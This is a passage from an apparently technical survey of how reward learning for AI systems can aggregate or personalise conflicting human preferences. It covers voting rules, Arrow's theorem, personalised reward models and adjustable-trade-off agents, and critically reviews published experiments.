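Changing the scale of some people's values can change which agent a rule picks, even when those people would make the same choices. If the three who want style valued every agent 20 points lower, the shift that changed MaxMin-RLHF's result in the last section, they would make the same choices, even between gambles. The averages would keep their order, but max-min would pick Careful. If the seven instead valued every agent half as much, their choices between gambles would also stay the same, but the average would pick Balanced, with 3.9 against 3.5 for Quick. The Nash product gives the same ranking after the halving,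 because every agent's product shrinks by the same factor, but not after the subtraction. Majority rule and the Borda count give the same result after either change if people always vote for the agent they prefer, because these rules ignore how strong the preferences are.

So a developer who wants to use an average or max-min needs some outside measure of how strongly each evaluator feels. One option is to rescale every evaluator's scores to run from 0 to 1, but that treats an easygoing person's slight preference as if it were as strong as anyone's. Another is to ask how many extra seconds someone would wait for the style they like, but a person in a hurry will accept a shorter wait than a person with a free afternoon, even if both like the style equally. The Bradley–Terry formula measures strength by how consistently a person picks one option over another, so an indecisive person counts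 for less. Halpern and colleagues mention the time people take to answer as another clue to how strongly they feel, though a slow answer could also come from a slow reader.

None of these measures is good enough to support fine distinctions, such as between averages of 7 and 6, but they can still be useful when the differences are large. Hardly anyone doubts, for example, that missing a medical appointment is worse for one person than a curt reply is for another.

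Asking evaluators how strong their preferences are also gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the three who want style rate Balanced at 10, its average rises to 7.2 and it beats Quick. The seven can then rate Balanced at 0, which lowers its average to 3. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using the median to protect against this. In their example, three evaluators honestly rate an answer at 3, 6 and 6. The first can pull the average from 5 down to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3, but the median stays at 6. This protection works as long as each evaluator only wants the group's rating to be close to their own. Quick's median rating is 10 however the three rate it, so the median protects against exaggeration by giving their ratings no weight.

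### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A developer could avoid these problems by collecting only rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has a price. He asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without circles and meets two further conditions:

- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on any other option. (This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

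The only rules that satisfy all of this are dictatorships, in which the group ranking always follows one particular person's strict preferences.

The trouble starts with circles. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

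A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Three reasonable voting rules then pick three different winners. The Borda count picks C, which few voters rank last. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority, picks B.

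Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out sensible group choices or ways of combining evaluators' preferences. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that one has to give up the independence condition, at least in part, and all three of these rules do so. The drawback is that adding options can change the winner, as copies of Balanced did under the Borda rule. This is a nuisance and sometimes unfair, but much less serious than dictatorship.

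The theorem also doesn't apply in some common situations. With only two options, a majority vote meets every condition. With more options, majority votes can't produce circles if the number of voters is odd, everyone places the options in the same order on one scale, say from fastest to slowest, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The disagreement between speed and style in the first table has this form. Finally, the theorem applies only to rankings. If evaluators give values that are comparable between people, averaging them satisfies unanimity and independence without a dictator, but the difficulty is then again how to measure strength of preference.

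### Building a rule into training

Conitzer and colleagues propose two places where a developer could insert an explicit rule. A small jury could rank the answers to each request, and a voting rule would combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them. This needs several people per request, but the developer doesn't have to compare how strongly they hold their preferences. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings of a sample that represents everyone affected. That would allow any of the rules in the table, but people who never judged an answer would be represented only by the model's guesses about them.

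Whatever rule the developer picks, the reward model has to be able to express its result. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. They proved that fitting such a reward with the Bradley–Terry formula can reverse a preference that everybody shares. The following invented example simplifies their proof. Seven evaluators like speed but care three times as much about a point of courtesy, and three evaluators simply want the agent to be slow:

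| Agent | Speed | Courtesy | Value to the seven | Value to the three | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 500 | −200 | 1.06 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 400 | −100 | 0.66 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.005 |

All ten evaluators prefer D to C. But if each evaluator compares every pair and always picks the agent they prefer, the best-fitting weights are roughly 0.0040 points for speed and 0.0026 for courtesy, which put C above D. The other five pairs split seven to three and involve large differences, so they largely determine the weights. C and D are so similar that ranking them correctly would hardly improve the fit. A reward model that could give each agent any score would match the Borda count and rank D above C.

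The problem remains if the developer first replaces each set of votes with the majority's verdict, which Halpern and colleagues say is common practice. A rule that uses only verdicts can't distinguish ten votes to none from seven to three. Ge and colleagues prove that every such rule whose output has to be a weighted sum of features will sometimes override a unanimous preference.

Ge and colleagues' own rule considers only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect all unanimous preferences. Of the agents that these rankings allow in first place, it chooses the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. In the example it returns A, B, D, C. The rule needs only the majority's preferences between agents and a list of unanimous preferences, and a developer could estimate both from a sample. Ge and colleagues present the rule as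 theory and didn't train anything with it.

It also always ranks the majority's favourite first, so it would choose Quick over Balanced however little the seven cared. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), which examines what is lost by imposing these conditions, treats it as obvious that the final ranking should agree with both unanimous and majority preferences. Agreement with unanimous preferences is hard to dispute, but agreement with majority preferences is contested, since Harsanyi and Rawls would both let a strongly affected minority outweigh an almost indifferent majority in some cases.

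Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback (unrelated to the Nash product), doesn't use a score. It trains a policy to win comparisons against any rival policy. If one option beats each of the others by a majority, the policy always chooses it, so in the table of ten evaluators it would always choose Quick. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the policy randomises. For the 23 voters, it would choose A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%, because no option wins more than half the votes on average against this mixture.

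Gölz and colleagues show that this method has the best possible guarantee for the average. Its loss never exceeds the unavoidable factor from the last section, about 5 on a ten-point range. This holds even when the method must stay near the starting model, provided it is compared with the best policy that stays equally near. The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't help the three people who get nothing from Quick.

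### A comparison in practice

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried several rules in actual training. They used Gemma-2B, a small open language model, and international opinion surveys with 2,554 questions. Each country was treated as one group, and training was federated, meaning each group's data stayed on its own machine. The language model answered a question, a small model for each country scored the answer by how well it matched that country's opinions, and a central server combined the scores.

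The server used the lowest score, the highest, the average, or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. The adaptive rule extends a formula that runs from one extreme to the other:

combined score = (1/α) × ln(mean of exp(α × score))

The combined score is close to the lowest score when α is large and negative, close to the average when α is near zero, and close to the highest score when α is large and positive. In the table of ten evaluators, the choice switches from Quick to Balanced when α falls below about −0.09. A developer who finds both the average and max-min too extreme could therefore choose an α that falls between them, though it isn't obvious how to justify a particular value.

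In one task the model had to rank the possible answers to a question by their popularity. With a reward that counted correct positions, and counted the top ones most, the results on the same measure were as follows (1 is perfect):

| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.53 | 0.44 |

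Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule helps the worst-served group most, citing a score of 0.61. In their results, however, 0.61 is the rule's average score. Its score for the worst-served country is 0.45, slightly lower than under plain averaging. Oddly, the rule based only on the lowest score did least for the worst-served country. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, so they may well be due to chance.

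In another task, the model estimated what share of people would choose each answer. When it was trained on one common measure of similarity, all four rules gave the same average error and the same worst error, to two decimal places. The test probably contained too little conflict to separate the rules, because one forecast can be fairly close to the opinions of many countries at once. The researchers acknowledge that the surveys may be relatively easy in this respect. The experiment included nothing like the choice between Quick and Careful, where any gain for one group is a loss for the other.

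### Which rules the data can support

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, ask which rules make sense if a developer has only comparisons. They assume that people fall into types and that everyone chooses by the same formula, such as Bradley–Terry. Many different sets of values then predict the same choices, as the subtraction of 20 points showed. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' values gives the same ranking of the options for all of these sets. Rankings by max-min or the Nash product would depend on numbers that the developer can't learn from comparisons.

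This is a good reason not to apply max-min to learned rewards as they stand, but it isn't a moral argument for the average. A developer who knows from another source that the three evaluators would miss their appointments has the information that the comparisons lack. The proof also assumes that strength of preference is linked to hesitation in the same way for everyone, which is what makes one person's point comparable with another's.

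One of the paper's examples shows that the moral question stays open. Three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Here too, a pooled reward narrowly favours the medium option. Shirali and colleagues consider this a defect, which they call "mediocrity promotion", and they are right if options are judged by their average value. However, short and long summaries are each worth nothing to two of the three types. The medium summary is the only one worth something to all three, so it would be chosen under both max-min and the Nash product.

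A developer who chooses the average still has to learn it, and anonymous comparisons aren't enough. It helps to know which two comparisons came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct direct preference optimisation, though only approximately. Halpern and colleagues report work showing that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is, if values are weighted sums of features and some further conditions hold. In principle, a developer could then apply any of the rules, provided they had also decided how to compare values between types.

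Shirali and colleagues prove that, even if every type judges every pair, a training formula that adjusts the policy directly and reliably reaches the best average can use only the pairs on which all types agree. It would have to discard every comparison of Quick, Careful and Balanced, since the two groups disagree about all of them. To use the pairs on which types disagree, the developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and combine their scores afterwards, which takes more computing and storage.

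## Reward models that keep evaluators apart

To use comparisons on which people disagree, a developer has to score the same behavior differently for different people. Training a complete reward model for each person isn't practical, since even the simulated backflip took 900 comparisons. Researchers therefore use the same model for everyone, except for a small part that varies by person. That part can be the person's type, a set of weights, or a short description that a network infers from their choices.

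### A few types of evaluator

A mixture model contains a fixed number K of reward functions, and estimates how likely each evaluator is to follow each of them. If π_k(u) is the probability that evaluator u follows function k, then

P(u prefers A to B) = Σ_k π_k(u) / (1 + exp(−(r_k(A) − r_k(B))))

Training alternates between estimating each person's probabilities from their choices and refitting every reward function, with each person's comparisons weighted by those probabilities. The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm worked similarly but assigned each evaluator to a single reward function. Both algorithms need data that show which comparisons came from the same person, but they don't need to know who that person is.

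For a new person, the model starts with each type's share of the population as the probability that the person belongs to that type, then updates the probability after every choice. Suppose 60% of people are a speed type, who pick the faster of two agents 80% of the time, and the other 40% are a style type, who pick it 30% of the time. If a new person picks the faster agent, the probability that they are a speed type rises from 60% to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12) = 80%. If they do so again on another pair, it rises to 91%.

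These probabilities express uncertainty about which type a person is, not a taste that falls between two types. Quick, Careful and Balanced from the last section are worth 10, 0 and 6 to one type and 0, 10 and 6 to the other. A person halfway between the types values them at 5, 5 and 6, and picks Balanced over Quick 73% of the time. A mixture that gives this person a 50% chance of being each type predicts 51%, because one type would almost always pick Quick and the other would almost always pick Balanced.

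A mixture model also returns K groups whether or not they exist. If the importance of speed varies gradually across the population, a model with K = 2 will still produce a speed group and a style group. Better predictions for people left out of training don't prove the groups are real, because two groups describe a gradual range better than one.

### Shared features with personal weights

The second design gives every person their own mix of the same ingredients:

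r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x) = w_u1·φ₁(x) + w_u2·φ₂(x) + …

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers that describes a behaviour x, such as its style and speed, and w_u is the list of weights person u gives to those features. A negative weight means the person dislikes the feature. Barreto and colleagues train a network to produce the features while fitting weights for each person who supplied comparisons. Nobody has to name the features, but each comparison must be labelled with an anonymous code for the person who made it.

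Fitting the model to a new person means learning only the weights, since the features stay fixed. This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, which a computer can solve quickly and reliably.

Their theoretical analysis favours many people over many comparisons per person. More comparisons from the same few people don't remove the error from sampling so few. For a fixed budget, their bound on the error is lowest when every comparison comes from a new person. In practice, though, each person needs to supply more than one comparison. With only one, some set of personal weights will fit it for almost any features, so training can't identify which features matter.

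### Finding one person's weights

Suppose the features are style points and seconds, so that a person's score is style − k × seconds, as for the navigation agent. In each comparison, one option has more style and the other is faster. The person should pick the more stylish one if k is lower than the extra points divided by the extra seconds. An invented new user makes three choices:

| The more stylish option has | The user picks | So k is |
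|---|---|---|
| 6 more points, 4 more seconds | the more stylish one | below 1.5 |
| 1 more point, 5 more seconds | the faster one | above 0.2 |
| 5 more points, 5 more seconds | the more stylish one | below 1 |

After three comparisons, k lies between 0.2 and 1. A fourth comparison that offers 3 points for 5 seconds splits this range at 0.6. If the user picks the more stylish option, k is between 0.2 and 0.6, and otherwise it is between 0.6 and 1.

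Halving the range isn't always the best use of a question. If the agent can only take the Direct or the Central route, the choice between them changes at k = 0.875. A user who picks the faster option in the fourth comparison could still have a k on either side of that value. Asking whether 7 extra points are worth 8 extra seconds, which is the actual difference between the routes, would show which one the user prefers with a single question.

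Real people also choose inconsistently, so no single answer rules out a value of k. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with k = 0.4 picks the more stylish option in the fourth comparison 73% of the time, and a person with k = 0.8 does so 27% of the time. If both values seemed equally likely beforehand, one such choice raises the probability that k = 0.4 to 73%, and a second on an equivalent pair raises it to 88%. With more features, the developer has to estimate more weights in this way.

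### What Barreto and colleagues found

Barreto and colleagues tested their model with simulated evaluators on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 pairs of language-model answers. They defined 13 features of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and had each evaluator either like or dislike each one, which allows 8,192 different evaluators. The reward model, built on a small version of Gemma, received only the evaluators' choices and had to learn its own features.

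For 500 new simulated people, the model predicted around 70% of choices correctly after 10 comparisons each. It did well after 30, and further comparisons helped only slightly. These numbers are plausible for this population, because each comparison splits people into at most two groups. Identifying one of 8,192 possibilities therefore takes at least 13 comparisons, even when people make no mistakes, as in this simulation.

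Several alternatives did worse with 10 comparisons. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled reward model was no better than using the pooled reward. That suggests developers need to model evaluators separately from the start of training, because a pooled model may never learn the features on which they differ. Networks with more flexible evaluator-specific parts also did badly, probably because 10 comparisons were too few to fit them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the 10 choices in their prompt, did no better than chance, but both are now old models.

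The advantage depends on how much people disagree. When each feature was as likely to be liked as disliked, every simulated person was as likely to occur as one with the opposite preferences, so no pooled reward could beat 50% accuracy on average. The new model's accuracy hardly dropped as disagreement grew, if it learned at least 32 features.

To get closer to real people, the researchers used existing reward models as evaluators, 8 in one dataset and 10 in another. Each had been trained on the pooled judgements of a group of people. Given 50 comparisons from a reward model that wasn't used in training, the personalised model matched or clearly beat the pooled one in most cases. The researchers had removed every pair on which two or fewer evaluators disagreed with the majority, so the test doesn't show how much the method would help on a normal set of pairs.

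### Describing a person by a point

With a weight on each feature, a person can want more or less of something, but not a medium amount. A parent who wants exactly two questions doesn't fit a single weight on the number of questions. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed ideal points for such cases in 1950. Each person has a favourite spot in the space of features, and likes an option less the further it is from that spot:

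r_u(x) = −(distance between φ(x) and p_u)²

If an evaluator's ideal point is two questions, an agent that asks two scores 0, and an agent that asks none or four scores −4. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with a mixture model, so that people share one space and the model needs only a few comparisons from a new person. The paper reports only that its accuracy is competitive with strong alternatives, but the tests used real people's choices between summaries and between images.

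A model with personal weights can represent the same parent, whose ideal point is 2, if its features include both q and q². The parent's score, −(q − 2)², expands to −q² + 4q − 4, so the weights are −1 on q² and 4 on q. The −4 is the same for every option and doesn't affect choices.

### Inferring a description from a few choices

In variational preference learning, a network works out the description of the person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads several comparisons by one person and returns a short list of numbers z, along with how uncertain each number is. A reward network then scores behaviour x as r(x, z), and the usual formula becomes

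P(u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z_u) − r(B, z_u))))

Training maximises the log-probability of the person's choices minus a penalty for descriptions that differ from a standard bell curve. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individuals. As with the other two designs, the data must group comparisons by person. The encoder can describe a new person without further training once they have answered some questions, between two and eight in the language experiments.

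The researchers found that the scale of the learned scores varied widely between people, which made it harder to train an agent for all of them. They replaced each score with the average probability that the person would prefer that option to others in the data. This average is in effect a Borda count for one person, and it always lies between 0 and 1. They also achieved the same performance with half as many questions by choosing those whose answers should reveal the most about z.

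In simulated control tasks, users differed on where a robot should put a bowl or which property it should sort objects by. Agents with a personalised reward succeeded more often than agents with a pooled one. In a language test based on UltraFeedback, one simulated user valued helpfulness and another honesty. A GPT-2 reward model predicted 74.8% of their choices with the new method and 49.8% with a pooled reward. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which the two users agreed or had no clear preference, so a pooled reward could hardly do better than chance. With four users, the gap narrowed to 61.5% against 53.5%.

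### When the description has no effect

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that variational preference learning can revert to a pooled reward. The encoder gives everyone nearly the same description, and the reward network learns not to use it. Kim and Kim report this failure, known as posterior collapse, when there are few comparisons per person and the reward network is powerful.

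They test for it by reversing all of a person's choices, which should produce a very different description. In a simple test about pets, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reversed the sign of the description, as it should, but an 8-billion-parameter model returned the same description for both sets of choices. On the harder UltraFeedback test, people with different tastes ended up in one cluster. Poddar and colleagues had found clear clusters on a version of that test with GPT-2, so the failure depends on the set-up.

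Kim and Kim's remedy is a training penalty that applies unless reversing the choices also mirrors the resulting description. They report that it reduces collapse and improves predictions. Personal weights have this property automatically, because reversing every choice in a logistic regression reverses the sign of every weight. With this simpler model, Barreto and colleagues also got 61.6% on a close reproduction of Poddar and colleagues' four-user test, compared with the published 61.5%.

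### A test on agents, with and without identities

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, compared these methods on simulated agents. Each simulated user cared about one objective, such as driving fast, keeping to the right lane or opening a microwave. Their own method learns a set of directions in which behaviour can vary, then estimates how much a new user likes each one. One version uses evaluators' identities and the other doesn't. These are the percentages of new comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly:

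| Task | Pooled reward | Variational | Kalra, no identities | Kalra, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 70.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| Moving a humanoid body | 76.3 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Reaching one of four points | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| Kitchen, two possible jobs | 50.0 | 50.4 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Kitchen, three possible jobs | 53.2 | 51.4 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| Kitchen, four possible jobs | 55.3 | 51.7 | 72.2 | 78.4 |

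Variational preference learning did worse than the pooled reward in five of the six tasks. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than its inventors would, which could explain the result. But the collapse that Kim and Kim describe, and that Kalra and colleagues also observed, would produce the same pattern.

Personalisation helped most in tasks such as the kitchen, where users wanted different jobs done. It helped less in the highway and humanoid tasks, which are closer to a choice between style and efficiency because speed competes with lane-keeping or with saving energy. Without identities, the gains over a pooled reward in those two tasks were only 8.4 and 1.6 points.

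Kalra and colleagues' method can work without knowing which user made which choice. It describes each trajectory by a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the chosen one's, and runs principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these differences vary most. If a user picks the other trajectory, a difference of (3, 1) becomes (−3, −1), which lies just as far from zero on the same line. Choices therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which the analysis normally subtracts first. When opposing users cancel each other out, that average is close to zero and the choices have almost no effect on the directions.

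So the version without identities mostly learns how the recorded trajectories differ, and gets nearly all its information about preferences from the new user's own comparisons. This is enough if people care about the things that vary most. If an agent's recorded trajectories differ mainly in speed and only slightly in tone, the method could miss a preference about tone. A developer can guard against this by keeping more directions, but has to choose how many in advance.

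Correct predictions also don't guarantee good behaviour. In the kitchen with four jobs, agents trained with the version without identities succeeded in under 5% of attempts, although its reward model predicted 72.2% of choices.

### People who agree but care more or less

Two people may both prefer the faster agent while one cares about it far more. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, adapt direct preference optimisation to this kind of difference. They multiply the gap between two scores by a sensitivity s, which they draw from a learned distribution:

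P(A preferred to B) = average over s of 1 / (1 + exp(−s·(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose half the population has a sensitivity of s = 0.2 and the other half has s = 3. If A scores one point higher, the two groups pick it 55% and 95% of the time, or 75% overall. If A scores three points higher, the overall share rises only to 82%, because the first group still picks A just 65% of the time. If everyone had the same sensitivity, set to match the 75%, the share would rise to 96%. The slower rise can reveal a spread in sensitivity without any record of who made which choice.

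Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance for one small language model, Pythia-2.8B, as judged by another language model. On a dataset with over 1,500 annotators, their method also increased the average gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers across groups of people. A larger gap can mean only that the model is more confident, not that more people get the answer they want.

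The method can't represent the two parents from the tablet example. Because s is always positive, everyone in the model prefers the option with the higher score, and people differ only in how reliably they pick it. The method also learns a distribution for the population, not a value for each person.

### Does it work with real people?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated evaluators whose disagreements the researchers built in. In the largest collection of real votes discussed so far, Prolific found that mixtures of preference types did not improve predictions of which model a person would pick, and that a person's earlier reasoning barely helped. This is a serious problem for the whole approach because, if people mostly agree about which answer is better, personal rewards add complexity and make the developer more likely to be misled by chance.

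But the data were poorly suited to finding personal tastes. The average person cast about two votes, and only 2,386 people cast five or more. Barreto and colleagues needed 10 to 30 comparisons from each simulated person, even though the simulated people never made mistakes. Each vote also concerned a different private conversation, so a person rarely faced the same trade-off twice. The predictors used measures of the conversations that may not have captured what people disagreed about, in which case no set of personal weights could have helped.

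Some of these obstacles are smaller for agents. A person who books a ride every morning faces the same choice each time between a quick booking and a second check, and a developer can build pairs that differ only in that respect. Developers are also evenly split over who should review a coding agent's changes, which suggests a lasting difference that a profile could record. On the other hand, comparing two agents at work takes the user longer than comparing two written answers. If a company only collects an occasional thumbs-up from each user, Prolific's result probably applies to agents too.

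Preferences that change with the task are a problem for both chat and agents. In the target-catching game, the favourite agent changed with the number of targets. A single set of weights on features like "takes few valuable targets" would miss this change. A model can include the situation in its features, for example by separating speed on urgent tasks from speed on other tasks, but it must then learn more weights from each person.

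A developer could run a fairly small study to test whether personal rewards are worth having. They could ask a few hundred users for 30 comparisons each, fit weights for each user, and predict the choices the same people make a week later on other tasks. They would also need to compare these predictions with those of a pooled reward and of a personalised model trained after shuffling the comparisons between users. If the model trained on the real data doesn't predict better than the shuffled one, it hasn't learned anything lasting about the individuals.

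## Agents whose trade-off can be adjusted

A personal reward describes what one user wants, but a developer still has to train an agent to behave that way. Training a separate agent for every user would take too long and cost too much, so researchers often train a conditioned policy, a single policy that takes a trade-off weight or a description of the user as an input and behaves accordingly.

### One policy for many weights

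Training a conditioned policy takes a fairly small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. At the start of each attempt, the algorithm picks a random trade-off weight, gives it to the policy along with the state, and uses it to score the attempt. Over many attempts, the policy learns which behaviour scores highest under each weight. In the example of the three routes through a level, where the score was style − k × seconds, it would learn to take the Central route when k is below 0.875 and the Direct route when k is higher. The two designers who disagreed about these routes could then use the same network with different values of k.

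*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated humanoid and a two-legged robot that copy recorded human movements. Six of the seven parts of the reward measure how closely the character matches the recording, for example in joint angles and speed, and the seventh rewards smooth movement. These aims conflict because the recordings contain movements that the character can't physically reproduce, so a character that follows a dance very closely starts to jitter.

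For each attempt, the computer draws seven weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely. The algorithm learns to predict future reward separately for each of the seven parts, and combines these predictions using the current weights when it updates the policy. Training took about five days per character on one graphics card, which ran 8,192 simulations at once.

Under equal weights, the conditioned policy learned more slowly and earned less total reward than an agent trained only for those weights, though Alegre and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with longer training. They also tried 8,192 combinations of weights and found that none of the resulting behaviours beat another on all seven counts. This is good evidence that the weights produce real trade-offs, but the test only compares the policy with itself, so an agent trained for one combination might still do better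 on every count.

Adjustable weights saved the researchers time, because they could tune the physical robot's double pirouette in about a day, whereas each retraining would have taken five. They weighted speed heavily at the start, so that the robot turned fast enough, and smoothness heavily towards the end. They also trained a second network to choose the weights from moment to moment, which lowered the simulated humanoid's average joint error from 10.0 to 9.6 degrees compared with equal weights. So even one evaluator may need several trade-offs within a single movement. The researchers set the weights themselves, and the results don't show whether animators would find seven weights manageable.

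A policy trained on weighted sums also misses the trade-offs that weighted sums miss, so no setting of k will produce the Middle route. Alegre and colleagues note that in robot control the Pareto front typically curves outwards, in which case the policy misses nothing. Where the front curves inwards, a developer could give the policy a time limit instead of a weight and reward style only within that limit.

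### When the setting changes whether the task gets done

In *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), Hwang, Weihs and colleagues applied the same idea to a robot that searches a home for an object. Their examples are a user in a hurry and a user whose child has just fallen asleep, who would rather wait than hear the robot bump into furniture. The policy takes weights for five aims: finishing quickly, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety, which includes avoiding collisions. After training it in 10,000 simulated houses, the researchers ran 100 searches per setting in houses it hadn't seen, each time giving one aim four times the weight of the others:

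| Aim with the highest weight | Object found | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 60% | 86 |
| Finishing quickly | 56% | 52 |
| Short path | 65% | 115 |
| Exploring the house | 68% | 159 |
| Looking at many objects | 65% | 95 |
| Safety | 50% | 52 |

Hwang and colleagues treat finding the object as a default expectation that users don't trade away. In the table, however, the robot finds it 18 points less often when safety has the highest weight than when exploring does, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The safety setting also seems to have worked in a way the parent of a sleeping child wouldn't want, since its searches were as short as the hurried robot's and half of them failed. A robot can avoid collisions by giving up early as well as by moving carefully. If a setting is meant to change only the style, the developer has to check that the success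 rate stays the same across its whole range.

The researchers also trained five separate policies, one for each aim. The conditioned policy found the object at least as often as the separate policy for the same aim. The difference was largest for exploring the house, where the separate policy wandered for 351 steps on average and found the object in only 20% of searches. So a conditioned policy doesn't have to be worse than specialised ones, although Alegre and colleagues found a gap between the two in their own comparison.

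### Finding the right setting for a person

Few users could say that they want a weight of 0.3 on exploring and 0.7 on safety, so Hwang and colleagues tried three ways of working out the weights. In the first, a person steers the robot through one search, and an algorithm looks for the weights that would make the trained policy most likely to make the same moves. In the second, the person compares recorded searches, either one against another or group against group, with all the searches in a group produced by the same weights. In the third, the person writes an instruction and ChatGPT translates it into weights.

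The researchers measured how similar the results were to weights that experts had chosen for five scenarios, where 1 means identical proportions. They then showed people two searches made for different scenarios and asked which one suited a given scenario better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| What the user provides | Similarity to the experts' weights | People chose the intended search |
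|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons, one search against one | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons, two searches against two | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons, five searches against five | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| One written instruction | 0.614 | 60.0% |

A program that ignored the user and weighted all five aims equally would have a similarity of at least 0.447, so the 50 ordinary comparisons gave worse weights than asking no questions. With 500 comparisons, the similarity rose to 0.897, but few users would answer 500 questions about a household robot.

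All three kinds of comparison in the table involve watching 100 searches, so comparing groups gave better results with the same amount of viewing and fewer answers. A single search can look careless because the robot started in an awkward spot, but several searches with the same weights are more likely to show the effect of the weights.

Even with nearly perfect weights, people chose the intended search only 65% of the time. This is probably due less to errors in inferring the weights than to the behaviour itself, because two settings often produce searches that look similar. The written instructions did better with people than expected from their similarity score, and they took the least effort. ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2023, so a current model might do much better.

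### Telling a language-model agent about its user

A user can set the trade-off for an agent built on a language model with an instruction such as "ask me everything at the start". Song and colleagues found that some behaviours hardly respond to prompting, so researchers have begun to train agents to follow such instructions.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, did this for agents that repair software and search the web. They first had a language model turn precise requests into vague ones, which shortened the average software request from 194 words to 11. They then had a second language model play the user, giving it the precise request and one of 20 preferences, such as short questions, multiple-choice questions or no questions. They used 12 of the preferences for training and kept the other 8 for testing.

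The reward for a session is the sum of three parts:

total reward = task score + question score + preference score

The task score runs from 0 to 1. The question score is +0.05 if the precise request contains the answer to every question. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would make the user do extra work, such as inspecting code. The preference score is +0.05 if the agent fully respects the preference, and otherwise a penalty that depends on the preference. The penalty is 0.1 for a long-winded question to a user who wants short ones, and 1, the maximum task score, for any question to a user who wants none.

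So a trade-off weight chosen by the researchers still applies to each simulated user. In a preliminary test without the bonuses and penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, about half of them good. With both, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good.

These are the results for locating the parts of a program that need to change, averaged over all 20 preferences, with 100 as the maximum:

| Agent | Task | Low effort for the user | Preference followed |
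|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| The same model, trained on the task score alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| The same model, trained on all three scores | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task score alone made the agent worse at following preferences. Adding the other two scores reversed this and lowered the task score by only half a point. The improvement also carried over to the 8 new preferences, but these were requests such as asking in Italian, avoiding commas or including a joke. They test whether the agent follows format instructions and involve no real conflict between speed and care.

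The last column counts only sessions in which the agent asked something, so an agent gets no credit for staying silent when the user wants no questions. After training, the agent asked at least one question in almost every session that began with a vague software request. If those sessions included users who wanted no questions, the agent failed to respect their preference.

Sun and colleagues also tested their agent with 33 people who had programming experience. They planned 300 sessions, with each of three agents working on the same 100 tasks. Participants' average overall ratings were 3.75 for the trained agent, 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved 85% of the problems and the trained agent 71%, so the trained agent's manner seems to have made up for much of the difference in skill.

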